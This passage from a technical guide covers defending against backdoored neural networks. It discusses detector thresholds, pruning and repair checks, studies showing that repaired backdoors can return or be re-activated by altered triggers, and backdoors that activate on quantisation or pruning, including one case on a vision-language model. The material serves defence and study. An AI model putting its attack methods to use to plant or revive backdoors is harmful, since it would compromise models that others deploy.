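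The same reasoning applies to a detector's threshold. Suppose one threshold catches 90% of infected models and flags 0.5% of clean ones, while a stricter one catches 99% and flags 10%. If 100 of 10,000 models are infected, the stricter threshold catches nine more infected models but refuses about 940 more clean ones. It is worthwhile only if accepting one infected model does more harm than refusing about 105 clean ones.

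Researchers usually choose thresholds without setting such costs. Berta and colleagues' J gives both error rates equal weight. With 1% of models infected, that amounts to treating a missed backdoor as 99 times as costly as a wrongful refusal. DFBScanner's developers chose thresholds that maximise the F1 score, which is

2 × correct refusals / (2 × correct refusals + wrongful refusals + missed backdoors).

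The set contained 864 infected models and 160 clean ones. Refusing every model would give an F1 of 92%, but if only 1% of the models were infected, it would give 2%. A recipient who expects few infected models should therefore set a new threshold.

A second detector can help the site refuse fewer clean models. Suppose it flags 90% of infected models and 5% of clean ones, and the site refuses only models that both detectors flag. If the two detectors' mistakes are independent, the site refuses about 87 infected models and five clean ones, but accepts ten more infected models than it would with the first detector alone. Detectors that look for the same sign of a backdoor tend to make the same mistakes, so the second should look for a different sign.

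### Whether to test a model before pruning it

Pruning can damage a clean model, which is a reason to test first and prune only the models that fail. Abad and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed don't discuss how the defence affects a clean model.

In experiments on clean CIFAR-100 models, average accuracy was 68.3% after NAD and 39.6% after I-BAU, two repairs based on fine-tuning. The highest average after any defence was 82.4%. Repairing a model as a precaution can therefore greatly reduce its accuracy, although neither of these methods prunes neurons. I-BAU left infected models with about the same accuracy, 38.2% at the highest poisoning rate, so testing first would not have prevented the loss in models that needed repair.

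The next table compares four policies for the 10,000 models, assuming that pruning removes 90% of the backdoors the detector caught and 90% of those it missed.

| Policy | Clean models refused | Clean models pruned | Working backdoors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune every model | 0 | 9,900 | 10 |
| Refuse flagged models | 94 | 0 | 3 |
| Prune flagged models only | 0 | 94 | 13 |
| Refuse flagged models and prune the rest | 94 | 9,806 | Fewer than 1 |

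Testing first spares nearly all the clean models, but pruning only the flagged models leaves the most backdoors, because the detector misses some and pruning fails on others. A cautious recipient may well prefer to prune every model if pruning lowers accuracy by half a point, but should test first if it lowers accuracy by ten points.

Another reason to test first is that some detectors name the suspected target class, which the recipient can then watch during the repair. But the same detector may be useless for checking the repair. DFBScanner reads only the final layer, so if the recipient prunes a convolutional layer without fine-tuning, its result stays the same whether or not the repair worked.

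### Checking a repair without the trigger

A recipient who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, but can check other things:

1. Keep a copy of the original model, and set aside some clean inputs that the repair will not use.
2. Measure accuracy on those inputs for each class, before and after the repair.
3. Plant backdoors with known triggers in copies of the original, repair the copies with exactly the same method and settings, and measure the attack success rate.
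4. Apply the same repair to a model known to be clean.
5. Repeat the checks after any later fine-tuning, quantisation or other compression.

#### Accuracy by class

Suppose a test set has ten classes of 100 pictures each. If a repair lowers accuracy on trucks from 93% to 73% and changes nothing else, overall accuracy falls by only 2 points. A recipient who prunes until overall accuracy has fallen by 4 points would not notice the drop on trucks.

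Some repairs can harm one class more than the others. LMR, the method in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues), first suppresses the suspected target class until the model can hardly recognise it, then restores it with a short round of fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning is too short, accuracy on that class suffers most.

With 100 pictures per class, an accuracy near 93% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a drop of 2 or 3 points in one class could be chance, but a drop of 20 points could not.

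#### Rehearsing the repair

The test backdoors should include several kinds of trigger, such as a patch, a blended pattern and a warp, because a repair that removes one kind may fail on another. Recipients can use the attack code from *BackdoorBench* (2024), which compares 12 attacks and 16 defences.

Testing a defence once against each attack is not enough. Abad and colleagues repeated the same BadNets experiment ten times for each defence. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half. Even if a defence succeeds in all ten runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

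A rehearsal also differs from the real case because the recipient adds the test backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model. The attacker may have trained the real backdoor in from the start, and that kind may be harder to remove. Training each rehearsal model from scratch would be more realistic, but a recipient who can do that may not need the suspect model.

#### A clean model for comparison

The clean model should have the same design as the suspect model. It can be a public model from a trusted source or one the recipient trains, even if it is less accurate. If the repair lowers accuracy by 3 points on both models, the loss is probably a side effect of the method. If it lowers accuracy by 3 points on the clean model and 15 on the suspect model, the settings may not suit the suspect model, or its backdoor may share neurons with the ordinary task.

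#### What a pass does not prove

A model that passes these checks has kept its accuracy, and the same repair has removed backdoors that the recipient planted in similar models as a test. This doesn't prove that the attacker's backdoor is gone, because none of the checks uses the attacker's trigger. Testing with a reconstructed trigger doesn't prove it either, because a repair can disable the reconstructed trigger and leave the real one working, as happened in one of Wang and colleagues' face networks.

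### Backdoors that return

A repaired model may still contain part of the backdoor, even if researchers know the trigger and measure a low attack success rate. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, repaired infected image classifiers with five methods, including adversarial neuron pruning (ANP). They then trained each repaired model for five more epochs, or passes through the data, on 1,000 pictures. Most of these were clean, but a few carried the original trigger and the attacker's label. The number of poisoned pictures was less than 1% of the number in the original attack, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning.

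All five kinds of repaired model quickly relearned the backdoor when given extra training. In models repaired with ANP, the attack success rate rose back to about 82% on average. Clean models given the same training did not learn the backdoor, so the repaired models must have kept some trace of it.

One repair that did last was fine-tuning infected models on pictures with the real trigger and correct labels. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 1.3% after this repair and only 2.2% after the extra training. A recipient can't use this repair because it requires the trigger, but it shows that a backdoor can be removed permanently.

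#### Why the backdoor comes back so easily

To find out how far each repair had moved a model from its infected state, Min and colleagues mixed the two sets of weights:

W(t) = (1 − t) W(infected) + t W(repaired).

The mixture is the infected model at t = 0 and the repaired model at t = 1. For the ordinary repairs, the attack success rate was already above 20% when the mixture was about half repaired model. For the repair that used the real trigger, the rate was at or below 2% at that point, and the backdoor returned only when the infected model made up more than 80% of the mixture. The ordinary repairs had stopped at weights where the trigger no longer worked, but a small change to those weights could restore the backdoor.

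The researchers' own repair, path-aware minimisation (PAM), tries to move further away. It fine-tunes the model on clean pictures and on pictures with a reconstructed trigger, both with correct labels. At each step, it calculates the gradient at a point slightly closer to the infected model,

W + ρ (W(infected) − W) / ‖W(infected) − W‖,

where the backdoor is stronger, and applies that gradient to the current weights W. A larger ρ gives a more durable repair but costs accuracy, so the researchers raise it only as long as accuracy stays above a chosen minimum.

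| Dataset (ResNet-18, 5% poisoning) | Clean accuracy before and after PAM | Attack success after PAM | Attack success after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% / 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.8% / 75.6% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 73.1% / 68.2% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

PAM is much more durable than the five other repairs, but the paper overstates the results a little. It claims that after the extra training the average is below 4.5% on all three datasets and that the accuracy loss is about 2 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the average is 7.5% and the accuracy loss is 4.9 points.

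A recipient can run the same test on the rehearsal copies, whose triggers they know. If a few triggered pictures restore the test backdoor in a repaired copy but don't create one in a clean model, the repair has only suppressed the backdoor.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar result for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. After fine-pruning or channel Lipschitz pruning, 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate. The comparison did not include a clean model, so some of the recovery may be new learning.

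#### Altering the trigger instead of the model

An attacker who can't retrain a repaired model, because they don't control its later training data, can try changing the trigger. Min and colleagues trained a small network to add faint changes to triggered pictures, altering each pixel by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels. This raised the attack success rate on repaired models by an average of 66 percentage points and had little effect on clean models. Training the small network requires a retrained copy of the repaired model, although the researchers describe the attack as needing only queries. When they reused the changes on models repaired by other methods, the average success rate was 32.1%.

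In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) instead looked for one small change to the trigger that works on every picture. They tested six repairs against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. In the next table, the third column is for an attacker who can read the repaired model's weights, and the fourth is for one who can only send it inputs and see the scores.

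| Repair | Original trigger | Altered trigger, with weights | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

Small, carefully chosen changes can fool almost any image classifier, so Zhu and colleagues ran the same attack on clean models for comparison. Across four combinations of network and dataset, an attacker with the weights succeeded 61.7% of the time on clean models and 79.3% on repaired ones. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 design, the rates were 85.0% and 93.9%, so most of the attack's success there didn't depend on a leftover backdoor. The gap was much wider on Tiny-ImageNet, where the attack succeeded 39.8% of the time on clean models and 71.0% on repaired ones.

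Better evidence that the backdoors survived comes from the networks' activations. Zhu and colleagues selected the neurons that respond most to the trigger and measured how similar their activations on triggered pictures were to those in the infected model. For each layer they calculated

(S(repaired) − S(clean)) / (1 − S(clean)),

where S is the similarity to the infected model, and averaged the results over all layers. A score of 1 means that the neurons behave as they did before the repair, and 0 means that they behave as in a clean model. If S is 0.8 for the repaired model and 0.3 for the clean one, the score is 0.71. The scores stayed well above zero for all six repairs. FST had a notably high score despite its low attack success rate, probably because it resets the final layers and leaves the earlier backdoor neurons in place. Only someone who has the trigger and a clean model can calculate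 this score.

### Backdoors that appear after compression

People often compress a model before using it. One method, quantisation, rounds the weights to fewer possible values, such as the 256 that 8 bits can represent. Each rounding error is small, but an attacker can choose weights whose errors add up. If rounding shifts 1,000 of a neuron's weights by 0.004 in the same direction, and each of their inputs is 1, the neuron's sum changes by 4.

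An attacker can build a model that classifies triggered pictures correctly at full precision but misclassifies them once someone quantises it. Tests on the full-precision model will not reveal the backdoor, because it is inactive until quantisation.

Pruning a model to make it smaller can also activate a backdoor. Yang and colleagues tested a model in which the attack succeeded 0.4% of the time before pruning and 99.99% of the time after they pruned half of it. The attacker had designed the backdoor to appear when anyone prunes between 30% and 90% of the model, so a defender who prunes heavily could activate the backdoor they are trying to remove.

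Yang and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 models at full precision, using 1% of the clean data, then compressed them and measured the attack success rate. The first row of the table gives the average rate for nine ordinary attacks without compression.

| Backdoor | No repair | Fine-pruning | RNP | MNP | LMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8% | 24.6% | 13.6% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Appears after 8-bit quantisation | 99.7% | 84.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
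| Same, trained to imitate a clean model | 99.6% | 8.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Appears after pruning | 99.99% | 83.0% | 7.6% | 4.7% | 1.5% |

Fine-pruning failed in two of the three compression tests, and reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) failed in one. The paper lists magnitude-based neuron pruning (MNP) among the methods that can't handle such backdoors, but in its own results MNP reduced all three to below 5% and lowered accuracy by about 4 points on average.

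LMR is the researchers' own method. Like RNP, it makes the model unlearn its ordinary task, which reveals the target class c. It then trains on clean pictures from the other classes with the penalty

max(0, z_c − max z_j + 3), with the inner maximum over all j ≠ c,

where z_j is the score for class j. The penalty disappears only when another class leads the target by at least 3. Neither the trigger nor the rounding errors can then easily push the target into first place. The defender also removes the inputs to the final layer whose weights for the target class changed most during this training, so that later fine-tuning is less likely to restore the backdoor.

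Two defences designed for quantisation, EFRAP and LACPDA, reduced the attack success rate to below 2% on both quantised backdoors. They did almost nothing against ordinary backdoors, leaving average success rates of 89% and 81%.

A recipient should therefore run the checks on the exact version they will use, and run them again after any fine-tuning, which can activate a latent backdoor.

### Large comparisons of defences

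#### The 2025 evaluation review

Most results for a defence come from tests by the researchers who proposed it, usually on small datasets. Abad and colleagues' November 2025 review of how researchers test defences covers 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 73% of the defences relied on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, while only about 20% of the papers used the much larger ImageNet-1K. About 58% tested an attacker who knows the defence, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

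The researchers then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own:

| Part of the design | What they used |
|---|---|
| Datasets | MNIST, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K |
| Networks | ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer |
| Attacks | BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor, Narcissus |
| Share of training data poisoned | 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 20% |
| Defences | 15 or 16 (the paper gives both numbers), with their default settings |

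The 2,798 runs that finished and that the main analysis includes took more than 170 days of computing time.

Many defences that worked on MNIST failed on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, NAD gave the best overall results, with accuracy between about 65% and 75% on the convolutional networks, but the model still assigned about a quarter of pictures with the trigger to the attacker's class. On ImageNet-1K, NAD and I-BAU severely reduced accuracy, and several defences brought it close to zero. Only Metasift kept accuracy high (66% to 80%) and attack success at 1% or less. Metasift sifts the data before training, so it can't help someone who receives a finished model.

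Some defences didn't finish within ten hours, and some ImageNet-1K runs failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Few papers report how much time and memory a defence needs, though a recipient would want to know this before choosing one.

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings may have put some defences at a disadvantage. But a recipient who doesn't know the attack has little basis for choosing better settings, so the test is fairly realistic.

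The selected defences don't include fine-pruning or MNTD, so the failures on ImageNet-1K don't measure how either method would perform there. The failures are still a reason to doubt results from small datasets in general.

#### Comparisons that include pruning

In a 2024 comparison, Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 repairs, including fine-pruning, ANP, RNP and channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), against eight attacks on three datasets and four network designs, in 122,236 experiments. They assumed the defender has the model's weights and a small set of clean data but no triggered inputs, which is the usual position of someone who downloads a model. Most of the newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones.

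The pruning methods differ more in smaller tests. The next table gives average post-repair attack success rates from *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, which used six attacks, and from Yang and colleagues' tests of ordinary backdoors.

| Method | *Rethinking Pruning* | Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Yang and colleagues, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 61.0% | 24.6% | 11.7% |
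| ANP | 2.5% | – | – |
| CLP | 2.7% | – | – |
| RNP | 1.5% | 13.6% | 1.4% |
| MNP | – | 3.4% | 1.0% |

Fine-pruning did worst in all three tests. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* examined which neurons each method removed from the last convolutional layer of one infected model. Fine-pruning removed 88 dormant neurons, none of them likely backdoor neurons. RNP and CLP each removed only 33 neurons, including likely backdoor neurons.

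The averages can hide complete failures. After RNP, attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 13.6% of the time on average, mostly because of DFST, which still succeeded 99.9% of the time. Without DFST, the average is 2.8%.

The ImageNet column may also be too reassuring. Yang and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test of 1,200 pictures in 12 classes, a much easier task than the full 1,000 classes on which many of the defences in Abad and colleagues' experiments failed. Even on this easier task, fine-pruning lowered average accuracy from 82.5% to 76.1%, while MNP lowered it to 80.2%.
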